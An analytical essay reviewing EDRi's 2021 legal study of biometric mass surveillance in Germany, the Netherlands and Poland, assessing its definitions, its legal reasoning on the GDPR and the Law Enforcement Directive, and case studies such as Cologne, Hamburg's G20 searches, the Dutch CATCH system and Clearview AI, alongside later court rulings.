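# "The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU": EDRi's 2021 legal analysis of Germany, the Netherlands and Poland

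## What is the report, who wrote it and which laws does it apply?

*The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU* is a legal study of how police forces, public bodies and companies in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland use data taken from people's bodies, chiefly their faces and fingerprints. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of 45 non-governmental organisations with an office in Brussels, published it on 7 July 2021. Six students at the University of Edinburgh wrote most of it. The full text is about 160 pages long and has a different title on its title page, *A Legal Analysis of Biometric Mass Surveillance Practices*. In it, Montag, Mcleod and colleagues (2021) take the three countries in turn. They ask what legal basis each practice has, and mostly conclude that the basis is doubtful or missing.

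EDRi could use such a study in its campaign for an EU ban on "biometric mass surveillance", its term for using biometric data to watch people in public places, either indiscriminately or by targeting them arbitrarily. EU lawmakers were just starting work on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a general law on AI that could contain such a ban.

### The campaign for a ban

EDRi had taken its position nearly fourteen months earlier, on 13 May 2020, when Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) called on the EU and its member states, in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, to permanently stop all biometric processing in publicly accessible spaces that leads or could lead to mass surveillance. Ella Jakubowska and Diego Naranjo, who both worked in EDRi's Brussels office, were responding to a European Commission consultation on AI. In it, the Commission had proposed to treat facial recognition as "high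 risk" and subject it to mandatory checks. They counted at least 15 European countries that had tried biometric technology in public spaces.

They argue that mass surveillance is already unlawful under EU fundamental rights law. They also argue that the EU should expressly ban biometric mass surveillance, because existing law and its enforcement have not stopped governments and companies from practising it. Showing that the law has failed in practice requires cases from particular countries, which the students supplied a year later.

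In October 2020 EDRi and other groups launched Reclaim Your Face, a public campaign that later collected signatures through a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's formal petition procedure. More than 43,500 people had signed by April 2021, according to Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed*, an open letter from civil society groups. The total had reached 56,000 by the day of the report's launch, according to EDRi's *Depths of biometric mass surveillance in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland*. The organisers needed a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, to oblige the Commission to meet them and reply formally.

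The Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (EDPB and EDPS, *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, 2021). The EU's two data protection bodies adopted their joint opinion on it on 18 June and announced it three days later in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the independent national authorities that enforce data protection law, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. According to the law journal eucrim, this included faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other such signals, "in any context". Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the heads of the two bodies, wrote that remote biometric identification in these places "means the end of anonymity" (quoted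 in *EDPS and EDPB's Joint Opinion on European Commission AI Act Proposals*). The opinion did not bind the Commission, but *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, rated it likely to be influential because the two bodies enforce data protection law.

EDRi published the report 19 days after the two bodies adopted their opinion, and presented the report as support for it. The two only partly match, because the opinion called for a ban on recognition in publicly accessible spaces, while much of the report concerns other things, such as fingerprints on identity cards.

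### Six students and their client

The Edinburgh International Justice Initiative (EIJI) is a student-run group that offers free legal research to institutions working for victims of international crimes. Data protection is not its usual field. Luca Montag, then in the fourth year of a law degree, coordinated the team and covered Germany with Rory Macleod (spelled "Mcleod" on the title page). Lara De Mets, a master's student in international law, and Meghan Gauld covered the Netherlands; Fraser Rodger and Mateusz Pełka covered Poland. Each pair included a native speaker of the country's language. Benedict Coyne, from outside the group, supervised the project and gave detailed feedback.

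The students first looked for practices that fell within the scope of biometric mass surveillance, using legislation, court decisions, government and ombudsman publications, academic articles, press reports and freedom of information requests. They then analysed these practices under national, European and, where it applied, international law. This kind of search can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, because the students set out to find examples and don't describe what they looked at and discarded. They chose the three countries themselves and give no reason for the choice in their account of the method. They are generalising from a collection of cases when they conclude that biometric mass surveillance has become "regular practice".

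The published document contains both the students' research and text by EDRi. In their disclaimer, the students say that they are not lawyers or giving legal advice, and that their work should not be read as a political statement or as advocacy. They add that the text is marked as EDRi's where EDRi has framed the research for its own campaign. The marked parts are the foreword and the introduction to each country. The General Summary at the end is not marked, and EDRi's foreword quotes two passages from it as the words of "the researchers", so it is the students' work.

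In the foreword, EDRi makes a stronger claim about live facial recognition in Germany than the Cologne case study supports, so quoting it as the study's finding would be a mistake. EDRi writes that religious and LGBT+ communities in Germany "have been the targets of live facial recognition". In the case study, Montag and colleagues describe police cameras that are capable of live facial recognition and have places of worship and LGBT+ venues in view, but they cite no occasion on which the Cologne police switched the recognition on. Later in the chapter, they loosely count Cologne among the cities "using biometric surveillance tools".

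The translated summaries make the mix-up even easier. Montag, Mcleod and colleagues' Dutch summary, *The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU* (2021), and their German one, *Mehr und mehr biometrische Massenüberwachung in der EU* (2021), both name the students on the front and then open with EDRi referring to "our" policy work or "our" position paper.

In its foreword to Montag and colleagues, EDRi describes the research as "conducted on behalf of EDRi by independent researchers at the EIJI". The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Europe heading for 'open-ended biometric mass surveillance'* that the students "collaborated with EDRi staff". Both descriptions are fair. The students picked the countries, signed their own text and had a supervisor from outside EDRi, and since the EIJI works for free, presumably no fee depended on the result. But they were asked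 to write country reports on "biometric mass surveillance practices", which assumes that such practices exist. Jakubowska, lead author of the 2020 call for a ban, ran the project for EDRi and was the students' point of contact. They thank her for guidance throughout and for putting them in touch with important contacts. EDRi in turn thanks Bits of Freedom, the Chaos Computer Club and Fundacja Panoptykon, digital rights groups from the three countries, for their contributions.

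So "independent" here means that other people did the research and writing, not that they kept their distance from the client. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, which the students footnote heavily, mostly to public documents. The choice of cases and terms deserves more suspicion than the citations.

### What counts as mass surveillance

The report's definitions came largely from its client, EDRi. Montag and colleagues define mass surveillance as any monitoring or other processing of personal data that is not done in a "specific and lawfully 'targeted' way" against a specific individual, whether it covers groups or covers individuals "in an indiscriminate or general manner". They add that arbitrarily targeted surveillance can count too, because the authorities could use it against anyone without reasonable suspicion. Most of this repeats Jakubowska and Naranjo almost word for word,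 and they had drawn on a definition from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which all EU states belong. The entry on biometric processing even keeps their phrase "this paper".

The 2021 version adds the words "specific and lawfully" and the sentence on arbitrary targeting. Both additions widen the definition of mass surveillance. Read literally, the new wording covers police who use facial recognition to follow one named man without a legal ground. It also means that one has to decide whether a practice is lawful before deciding whether it is mass surveillance, so the conclusion that mass surveillance is unlawful follows partly from the definition. This problem affects the students' general statements about how widespread unlawful mass surveillance has become. Their analysis of single cases is mostly unaffected, because there they apply tests from statutes and court rulings.

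There is a decent argument for counting arbitrary targeting as mass surveillance, because if an agency can pick anyone without justifying the choice, everyone has some reason to feel watched. But the word "mass" then no longer indicates how many people are affected. The Polish chapter depends on this broader definition. One of its three cases is Pegasus, spyware that an agency uses against the phones of chosen people, and it is hard to see how that would otherwise qualify. The other two are a quarantine app with facial recognition and a bill on biometric identity cards. The students write that none of the three had yet developed into full-scale remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database.

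The students also define public space broadly, including streets, parks and hospitals as well as private property that the public can enter, such as shopping centres, stadiums and public transport. Including private property seems right, because commuters can hardly avoid a station, whoever owns it. The problem is that the students also cover cases outside public space, such as fingerprints given in an office for an identity card and a quarantine app used at home. Biometric processing also includes collecting and storing data that nobody has yet analysed, so a database can count before anyone searches it.

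*Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, a study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, had a narrower starting point than EDRi's report. It covered remote biometric identification and the cases in which this could "potentially" turn into mass surveillance. Counting a country's practices under each approach would give quite different totals.

### Which law binds whom

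The students apply the law as it stood when they wrote the report. They rely mainly on four European instruments, two of which protect rights in general terms.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights. Article 7 protects private life and Article 8 personal data, and other articles cover dignity, expression and assembly. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Governments may limit most of these rights, but Article 52(1) requires each limit to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate to a recognised aim. The Court of Justice of the EU in Luxembourg makes the final decision on what the Charter means.

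The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate, older Council of Europe treaty that also binds states outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom. Its Article 8 protects private and family life. People who think a state has violated the Convention can take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once they have exhausted the national courts, but they can't bring a case against a company there.

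The other two instruments are detailed rules on data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly to companies, local councils, schools and almost everyone else who handles personal data, but not to the police when they fight crime. It defines biometric data as the product of "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Ordinary video of a face is therefore not yet biometric data, even if the camera could run facial recognition but doesn't. Article 9 forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. The students focus on two exceptions, the person's consent and a substantial public interest.

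The Law Enforcement Directive applies to police and prosecutors when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 10 allows them to process biometric data only where this is "strictly necessary" and with safeguards for the people concerned. Jakubowska and Naranjo point out that consent is not a legal basis for this processing. Because it is a directive, countries implement it through national laws, including the Dutch Police Data Act and the German Federal Data Protection Act, whose section 48 repeats the strict necessity test.

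Whether the GDPR or the Directive applies depends on who processes the data and why, not where. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces for known shoplifters must follow the GDPR. If detectives later take a face from the same shop's video and compare it with a police database, they must follow the Directive. Some situations don't fit clearly under either. Jakubowska and Naranjo give the example of police who look for known offenders at a football match and also capture the rest of the crowd.

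National security work by intelligence agencies falls outside the Directive, though the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has argued that EU law does not cease to apply entirely when a state invokes national security. The students therefore apply the Polish constitution and the separate statutes of the agencies concerned to Pegasus. In Germany, the states make their own police laws. Those of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia, where Cologne lies, permit video surveillance of public places under certain conditions but don't explicitly address biometrics, so the students apply section 48 of the federal act.

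## How does the report test a practice, and does it read the law correctly?

Montag and colleagues never print their legal test as a checklist, and they apply it more carefully in some places than in others. But they go through much the same steps each time, most visibly in the Dutch chapter:

1. They identify who processes the data and for what purpose, which decides between the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive.
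2. They check whether the data are already biometric or still ordinary video.
3. They look for a legal ground: an Article 9 exception under the GDPR, or strict necessity under the Directive.
4. They ask whether the practice is necessary and proportionate: how many people it affects, what it has achieved and whether something less intrusive would have done the job.
5. They look for safeguards, such as a prior assessment of the privacy risks, outside control and the deletion of data on innocent people.
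6. They name the Charter and Convention rights that the practice touches.

This is a sensible order. Most of the students' conclusions depend on step four and very few on step six. At the end of their part on Dutch public bodies, they list eight rights with treaty articles for each, but don't argue most of them separately. Two of the citations are wrong, though nothing else in the analysis depends on them. For freedom of movement they cite Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life, and for taking part in public affairs they cite Article 9, which protects thought, conscience and religion.

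### Consent without a choice, and blanket retention

The students' argument about consent relies on *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum*, a 2013 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. Michael Schwarz wanted a German passport without giving his fingerprints. The Court found that passport applicants can't be said to consent, because they need the document to travel and have no way to object. The students extend this reasoning to train stations and other places people can hardly avoid, which seems fair.

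But Schwarz lost his case, as Biometric Update reported in *EU Court of Justice rejects challenge to biometric passports*. The Court ruled out consent as a justification but found another in preventing the fraudulent use of passports. So the judgment stops an authority from relying on consent that nobody could refuse, but it doesn't make processing without consent unlawful. The students cite it this way in both the German and the Dutch chapters, without mentioning in either passage how the case ended.

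They also read *S and Marper v UK*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, too broadly. British police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of a boy who had been acquitted and a man whose case prosecutors had dropped. The Court held that "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of such data from people suspected but not convicted violated Article 8 of the Convention. The students describe this as a ruling on the "processing and retention of biometric data" in general and use it against German street cameras. It would have fitted the Dutch police's face database much better, since acquitted people stay in it, but they don't cite it there.

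### The carnival in Den Bosch

In 2019 the organisers of a street carnival in the Dutch city of Den Bosch scanned everyone who entered, including people in costume. The system compared 11,381 faces with those of people who had a ban or had misbehaved at an earlier carnival. It found fewer than ten people with bans. The students take these figures from one article in a regional newspaper, *Brabants Dagblad*.

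The students treat the scan as the municipality's, although they write that "the organisers" ran it. This hardly affects which law applies, because the GDPR binds both the municipality and the organisers. Dutch law on municipal population registers doesn't cover biometric data, so the students turn to the two exceptions they consider available.

The first is explicit consent. The cameras scanned people automatically as they walked in, so nobody had a chance to agree, and even if there was a sign, silence doesn't count as agreement. Asking for consent is feasible. Biometric Update's *Dutch festival promoters split on face biometrics for event entry* reports that a festival in Limburg scanned only visitors who had given explicit permission.

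The second is a Dutch rule that allows biometric processing for authentication or security where a weighty public interest requires it. The standard example is guarding a nuclear power plant. Securing a street party is a much less weighty interest, and the system's own users called it a "luxury". The students add that, according to the Dutch data protection authority, councils may use camera surveillance only where milder measures are not enough.

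I think the students are right that the scan was probably illegal on these facts, though they cite no decision by a court or the authority about the carnival itself. The small number of hits supports that conclusion less than they suggest. Perhaps few banned people came, or some stayed away because of the cameras. Even if the system had found two hundred banned people, the other eleven thousand visitors would still not have consented, and stewards with photographs would still have been a milder option.

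### CATCH and its match rate

The Dutch police use a system called CATCH to try to identify unknown faces. Detectives submit a picture, for instance from a security camera, and the software compares it with pictures of suspects and convicts and returns a list of possible matches. Two experts then judge the result independently. The police adopt the more cautious opinion, and the strongest conclusion they can reach is that there are "a lot of similarities". According to the students, the database held 2.3 million pictures of 1.4 million people, which the police could keep for twenty to eighty years.

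Detectives use CATCH to solve crimes, so the Directive applies, together with the Dutch Police Data Act. The Act allows biometric identification only where it is "unavoidable", which the students reasonably equate with strict necessity. The police used the system 977 times in 2017 and got 93 matches. In 2018 they got 82 matches from 961 pictures, and in 2019 about 8% of 1,027 pictures led to a match. The students argue that because the success rate is so low, CATCH "has not proved to be necessary" in the vast majority of cases.

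I don't think this follows. A search fails when the person isn't in the database or the picture is too poor, and neither has any bearing on whether the detectives had another way to identify the suspect. A one in eleven chance of a name may well justify a search in an attempted murder with no other lead, while even a certain match might not justify one in a shoplifting case. The match rate is also a perverse measure of necessity, because the police could raise it by adding the whole population to the database, which by the students' reasoning would make the system easier to justify.

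The figures are relevant to proportionality because, with about 90 matches a year, the police hold roughly 15,000 people's faces for every match. One would still want to know which crimes the matches helped to solve, and the students rightly point out that the published figures don't show this.

Some of the report's other evidence against CATCH is weaker. It says that facial recognition elsewhere wrongly identified 81% of "suspects", but the source is a newspaper opinion piece about police forces in other countries, and the report doesn't show that those systems worked like CATCH. It also cites a Dutch court's 2019 acquittal of a man against whom prosecutors had only a CATCH match, and argues that this undermines the system's usefulness. But a match can give detectives a useful lead without being enough to convict, and one could also see the acquittal as a safeguard that worked.

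Their case is strongest on who is in the database. The database doesn't separate suspects from convicts, although the Police Data Act requires the police to distinguish them as far as possible. The police also failed to remove many people they had no reason to keep. Citing a March 2021 investigation by the news site Nu.nl, the students write that almost 180,000 people might have been eligible for removal and that the police had acted on only 14,914 requests, "0.83%". The correct share is 8.3%, which is still a poor record.

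The students first write that the database covers people recorded since 2010. They later object that the police search pictures taken before 2010, when the law set no minimum seriousness of offence for photographing a suspect. They don't explain how both can be true.

### CATCH since 2021

Sixteen days after the report came out, DutchNews.nl's *Police remove 218,000 photos from facial recognition database* (2021) brought better news on deletion. NL Times dated the removals to the previous year. The 218,000 are photos, whereas Nu.nl's 180,000 are people, so one can't subtract one figure from the other. But the new figure suggests that the students' figure, even when corrected, understates how much the police had deleted.

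A new algorithm for CATCH helped the Dutch police recognise more unknown suspects in 2024, according to *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*, an article in the Dutch trade magazine Security Management. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, lists the system as in use and as a high-risk AI system, with a data protection impact assessment. The police had introduced CATCH without such an assessment, which the students criticised, though they conceded that the law hadn't required one at the time.

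They might still worry about how the police describe their own powers. In Politie's *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*, the force's annual figures, the condition for comparing faces is that knowing the person's identity contributes substantially to preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. That sounds easier to meet than "unavoidable".

The police can also search a larger database of foreign nationals' faces. The students put it at around seven million people, who are in it only because they aren't Dutch. In 2023 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws counted 8 million photos of at least 6.5 million people, according to NL Times' *Millions of passport photos of innocent foreigners in face database* (2023). Searching it has stricter conditions than searching the main database. Under the rules the government set out to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of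 parliament, in its 2019–2020 session, an investigating judge must authorise the search in writing, and the offence must be serious enough for pre-trial detention. The police must also have reason to think the suspect is a foreigner, have run out of leads, or need a quick result.

The students seem to have chosen the wrong law. They apply the GDPR because immigration control falls outside the Directive. That works for the immigration authorities' own register, but under the students' first step the purpose determines which law applies, and the police search these faces to solve crimes. According to a letter from the Dutch government's migration department (Directoraat-Generaal Migratie, 2025), a separate CATCH database now holds a copy of all the face images from the register, solely for investigating and prosecuting offences. Searches for that purpose must meet the Directive's test of strict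 necessity.

Under that test the students would have had a stronger argument, since the police are searching images of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. As it is, they have to argue around a 2020 ruling by the Dutch Council of State, which found it necessary to collect foreigners' fingerprints and faces to prevent identity fraud, a different purpose from finding burglars.

### Where the report misstates the law

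The most serious mistake is about Article 10 of the Directive. Besides strict necessity and safeguards, the article requires one of three things: that EU or national law authorises the processing, that the processing is to protect someone's vital interests, or that the person has manifestly made the data public. The students merge the first two. In the German chapter they write that national law must authorise the processing "to protect the vital interests of the data subject". In the Dutch chapter they make vital interests a condition and leave out authorisation by law.

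Taken literally, this vital-interests condition would forbid nearly all police fingerprinting, since police rarely take fingerprints to save a life. The students don't rely on it to argue that CATCH is unlawful, and their objections about necessity and safeguards still stand once the error is corrected. But a reader who copied their summary of Article 10 into a complaint would misstate the law.

The report's account of the GDPR in the German chapter is too narrow. The report says the GDPR permits biometric processing in two circumstances, "namely" consent and a substantial public interest, but Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions, including employment law, medical care and legal claims. The report itself lists several of these from the German statute a few pages earlier. It also says that the Directive, "unlike the GDPR", does not require consent. The GDPR doesn't require it either, because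 consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6 and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9.

These mistakes matter little for crowd scanning, because most of the missing exceptions don't apply to it. A company might invoke the exception for data that people have manifestly made public, but walking down a street hardly makes a biometric template of someone's face public. The full text of Article 9 strengthens the report's argument on one point, because it doesn't let an organisation invoke a substantial public interest on its own judgement. Article 9 requires a basis in EU or national law that is itself proportionate, so the Den Bosch organisers would have needed such a law.

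### What the courts have decided since

In 2021 the students could fairly say that "strict necessity" had no settled meaning. They quoted the Article 29 Working Party, the former advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, which took the phrase as a call to pay particular attention to necessity. The Court of Justice has since ruled on strict necessity at least four times.

The first case came from Bulgaria, where the police had to take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone formally accused of an intentional offence. A woman accused in a tax fraud case refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2023) that a state may not collect such data systematically. The police must verify and demonstrate that collection is strictly necessary for a specific objective, and that they can't achieve it by less intrusive means. When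 the case returned, the Court added in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024), case C-80/23, that the police must make this assessment themselves and can't leave it to the judge who is later asked to enforce the collection.

Between these two rulings, the Court ruled on storage in case C-118/22, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024). Bulgarian police had kept a convicted man's data even after his legal rehabilitation, and would have kept it until he died. The Court rejected storage until death without any periodic review or right to erasure.

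The newest of the four rulings, from 19 March 2026, concerns a climate activist whom French police detained over a demonstration in Paris. He identified himself but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed (eucrim, *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*). A court acquitted him of the underlying offence but fined him €300 for the refusal. The Court of Justice held that reasonable suspicion alone does not justify taking the data, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026). The police must give clear, if brief, reasons in each case, and a penalty for refusing is lawful only if the collection was strictly necessary.

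An article on EDRi's website, *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* (2026), called the ruling a "scathing condemnation of France". That slightly overstates it, since the Court left the French judges to decide the case and accepted that such penalties can be lawful.

On the whole these judgments support the students. Strict necessity now clearly means more than usefulness, and the police have to prove it. So the argument about CATCH still partly holds. The match rate doesn't show that the system is unnecessary, but if the police can't say what their searches achieve, that counts against them.

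The rulings also point to a better objection than the one the students chose. The Court asks why the police need *this* person's data, but a database of 1.4 million people suggests that Dutch officers photograph suspects routinely. If they do so without individual reasons, they have the same problem as the French police. According to Utrecht University's *Expats, asylum seekers and foreign students in biometric police database*, the Dutch justice minister told parliament that the effect of the first Bulgarian ruling on the foreign nationals' database still needed study.

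However, none of the four cases was about searching with facial recognition, and the Court has not said that police may never build such databases. The standard is also still partly unclear. Nikiforov (2024), a legal scholar in Brussels, found the Directive ambiguous on judicial review and on how much data police may collect. The Court settled part of the judicial review question a month later.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on police use of facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Russian police had used it to identify Nikolay Glukhin from pictures of his one-man protest in the Moscow metro, and then apparently to find and arrest him there. The judges found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. They required detailed rules and strong safeguards for the technology, held that the need for safeguards is even greater when police use it live,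 and accepted that it could deter people from protesting. The students had made the same point about deterrence.

But Glukhin was a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody. Cocito (2024) stresses in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the Court called the technology highly intrusive but did not rule it out. So the judgment doesn't support the students' view that the safeguards around CATCH "cannot be sufficient". It gives more support to their complaint about reported Dutch trials of live facial recognition on police body cameras, for which they could find no published legal basis. *Glukhin* requires detailed rules to be in place before the police use such cameras.

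## What did it find in the three countries, and has it held up?

The report's best evidence of German police searching crowds for faces comes from Hamburg, where police ran facial recognition software on thousands of videos. Its best-known example is Cologne, where Montag and colleagues found cameras that could support facial recognition. Several of the Dutch and Polish findings involve no biometric data.

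### Cologne's 85 recordings

Since April 2016 the Cologne police have put 26 cameras into operation in front of the main station and around the cathedral. The students cite an estimate that the cameras observe 200,000 people a day. The police keep the recordings for 14 days in case someone reports a crime, and in 2017 they archived footage as evidence 85 times.

At 200,000 people a day, the cameras make 73 million observations a year, counting commuters again each day. That is roughly 860,000 observations for every archived recording. The students also write that less than 0.1% "of what was recorded" had value as evidence, but they don't show how they got this figure. Calculating it from the 85 archiving operations would require knowing how much footage each one covered.

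Any security camera in a busy place will have a terrible ratio, because nearly everyone who walks past it is innocent. The ratio also measures only one use of the cameras. Polizei Köln (2019), the city's police force, lists other aims in its privacy notice, including spotting and preventing crimes early and making people feel safer. The 85 recordings can't show how many thieves the cameras deterred, how many moved a few streets away, or how often an officer watching a screen sent a patrol. The number comes from *Kameras stoppen!*, a Cologne initiative against police cameras, which gives it on a web page about a lawsuit over them.

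A court decision gives the students better support. On 18 January 2021 the Cologne Administrative Court ordered the police to stop filming Breslauer Platz, the square behind the station, and its side streets. The court considered crime there low in absolute terms and the intrusion on the plaintiff's right to control personal data unreasonable. The students later write that the court's findings indicated that mass surveillance, "including biometric mass surveillance", had continued where crime wasn't rising. But by their own account the order concerned video surveillance, and the court didn't find that the police were using facial recognition.

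The order was also interim and covered only one square. In a separate urgent case about Ebertplatz, elsewhere in the city, the same court found that the applicant probably had no claim against the cameras (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, 2021). So the judges had no objection to police cameras as such, and the first order can't simply be extended to the 26 cameras on the other side of the station. The police justify each location by its crime figures. In a planning letter, they describe choosing four further places for cameras by mapping the density of crime (Polizei Köln, 2021).

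### Nineteen cities and one press release

The students call the Cologne cameras "biometric-ready", meaning they are technically capable of live facial recognition. They say the cameras "most likely" come from the German manufacturer Dallmeier. In April 2020 Dallmeier announced that police in at least 19 German cities were using its camera systems and software. This announcement is the source of the students' claim that Cologne and at least 18 other cities were "using biometric surveillance tools".

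The announcement comes from a company advertising its sales, and reaching that conclusion from it requires assuming that each city bought cameras that support facial recognition, that it also had the software, and that the police switched it on. The students give no evidence for the last two assumptions. Dallmeier offered facial recognition through a separate product, AnyVision, so a police force could own the cameras without it. The students concede that it is "unclear" to what extent anyone uses Dallmeier's main analysis software for biometric mass surveillance.

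In December 2020 the federal government and the railway company Deutsche Bahn announced about 3,000 more cameras at railway stations, with "intelligent video analysis" in some places. The students say this, too, strongly implies biometric processing. It might, but such software can also detect an abandoned suitcase or a person on the tracks without identifying anyone.

Capability still matters because once the police own suitable cameras, they can start recognising faces without anybody on the street noticing. The students reasonably worry that people can't know how closely the police are examining them. But these are risks, and EDRi presented them as fact when it announced that Cologne had "deployed facial recognition systems".

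"Biometric-ready" is also a less useful category than it looks. The students point out that even low-resolution pictures can be processed biometrically, so a lack of special cameras offers little protection.

### Hamburg

In Hamburg, for example, the police gathered footage from their own cameras, train stations and private recordings after the riots at the 2017 G20 summit (2018 in the report). They then used a program called Videmo 360 to measure the faces in it and search for suspects.

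*Face recognition after G20* (2019), an article drawing on the Hamburg government's answers to the state parliament, reports that the system held more than 15,000 videos and 16,000 images and was searched 782 times. It lists 3.57 terabytes of police material and 9.90 terabytes that people uploaded through a portal. The total, about 13.5 terabytes, is less than the 17 the students cite, but the difference hardly weakens their point.

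Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, objected to the police converting everyone's face, including those of bystanders, into searchable data. Its December 2018 order, *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg*, required the city to delete the database of mathematical face models that the police had been building since November 2017. Before the court hearing, the authority stressed in *Mündliche Verhandlung zum Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssoftware* that the police could keep the footage. Detectives could also go on looking through pictures by eye, as they always had.

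In October 2019 the city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg, reversed the order. The students say it did so mainly on procedural grounds, because the authority lacked the power to make it. They also report that the court read "strict necessity" as meaning "tactically sensible". They were right to treat this as the important part, because almost any search that might produce a lead is tactically sensible. That reading is very hard to reconcile with the EU Court's later rulings in Bulgarian cases, especially since most of the faces in Hamburg belonged to people whom nobody had accused of anything.

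By May 2020 the police had deleted the database, saying they no longer needed it for the G20 investigations, according to Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20*. The authority had wanted the database deleted, but it continued the court case because it also wanted a ruling on the principle. It successfully challenged the refusal of leave to appeal, HmbBfDI (2023) reported in its annual review for 2022. But the next review, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), lists the case as discontinued, so there was no appeal judgment on whether the police had been allowed to build the database.

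Other accounts of Germany also give more attention to Hamburg than to Cologne. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, an academic chapter, discusses two real uses in detail: the G20 searches in Hamburg and a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the federal authorities tested three facial recognition products. The students also cover Südkreuz, but more briefly than Cologne.

The Greens/EFA group's study, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, takes its German case studies from Hamburg, Berlin and Mannheim, where the police were testing software meant to detect suspicious behaviour. It was no calmer in tone than EDRi's report, and in its press release Greens/EFA (2021) wrote of an "alarming expansion" of biometric mass surveillance. The study came out more than three months after EDRi's report, so agreement between the two is not necessarily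 independent confirmation.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photos from the internet and lets its customers search them by face. In January 2020 a Hamburg resident asked what data it held on him. The company sent some search results and said it had deleted the photo he supplied. In May, although he hadn't asked again, it sent him more pictures of himself and of eight other people, which showed that it hadn't deleted his photo.

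The Hamburg authority at first rejected his complaint, saying the GDPR didn't apply, but with help from the Austrian privacy group noyb he persuaded it to investigate. In January 2021 the authority concluded that Clearview was monitoring people in the EU, that the GDPR therefore applied, and that the company had no legal basis for processing his biometric data. It asked Clearview only to delete the mathematical value representing his face, and didn't ask it to stop collecting other people's biometric data. The students call this an order, but the title of the document they cite describes it as a consultation before an order.

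From this one case the students infer that Clearview's processing of other Europeans' data is equally unlawful. That inference has held up well, although a preliminary letter was weak support for such a broad claim. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French authority added a further penalty in 2023 because Clearview hadn't complied. So the students' other complaint, that enforcement is slow and weak against a company with no EU office, has also held up.

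The Dutch chapter has less evidence about Clearview. It relies on a 2020 BuzzFeed News investigation that listed the Dutch government among the company's customers but didn't establish which part of the government was involved. The government denied that the police used the software.

### Dutch databases, doorbells and shops

The Dutch findings range from a face database of millions to coloured street lamps. The database, which covers foreign nationals, is the most serious. Besides the problems with police searches, the students cite the Dutch data protection authority, which criticised the law behind the collection in 2020. Two evaluations had not shown that the collection was necessary, and the authority couldn't see why the government didn't limit it to certain groups of foreigners. The students add that mistakes are more worrying here because the database contains only foreigners, so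 any false match will fall on a foreigner. The database doesn't involve watching people in the street, but it is biometric, enormous and includes people regardless of suspicion, so it comes close to what EDRi is campaigning against.

Camera in Beeld, by contrast, is a police register of privately owned security cameras, with 228,530 entries in December 2019. When a crime happens nearby, the police know whom to ask for footage, and they can compel the owner to hand it over. The register doesn't give them a live picture. Detectives can then run the footage through CATCH, the facial recognition system described above, which is what concerns the students. But in 2019 they ran only 1,027 pictures through it from all sources. Even if every one had come from a registered camera, that would be one search for about every 220 cameras.

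The students have a better argument about the cameras themselves. Dutch rules generally forbid private owners to film public space unless there is a specific threat or no way to avoid it, and 87.6% of the registered cameras film some public space. Some of these may be legal, because a camera on a front door that opens onto the pavement can hardly avoid filming it. But the police encouraged registration with free camera checks and assured owners that the register was not there to enforce privacy law. It's fair to criticise a police force for relying on cameras that may be illegal in its investigations.

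Some cities also gave residents free or subsidised video doorbells. In the Almere trial, burglaries fell in streets with the doorbells but fell just as fast in a comparison neighbourhood without them, while car break-ins increased. The police asked for doorbell footage twelve times. Ten of the recordings showed no recognisable face, and the other two led to further investigation but no convictions. When the Dutch government published the results, it nevertheless said in the headline that the doorbells made streets safer.

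This trial is some of the best evidence in the report because it includes a comparison group. It is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the students are right that it gave the government no basis for its headline. However, it is weak evidence of biometric surveillance, because footage without a recognisable face is of no use to CATCH.

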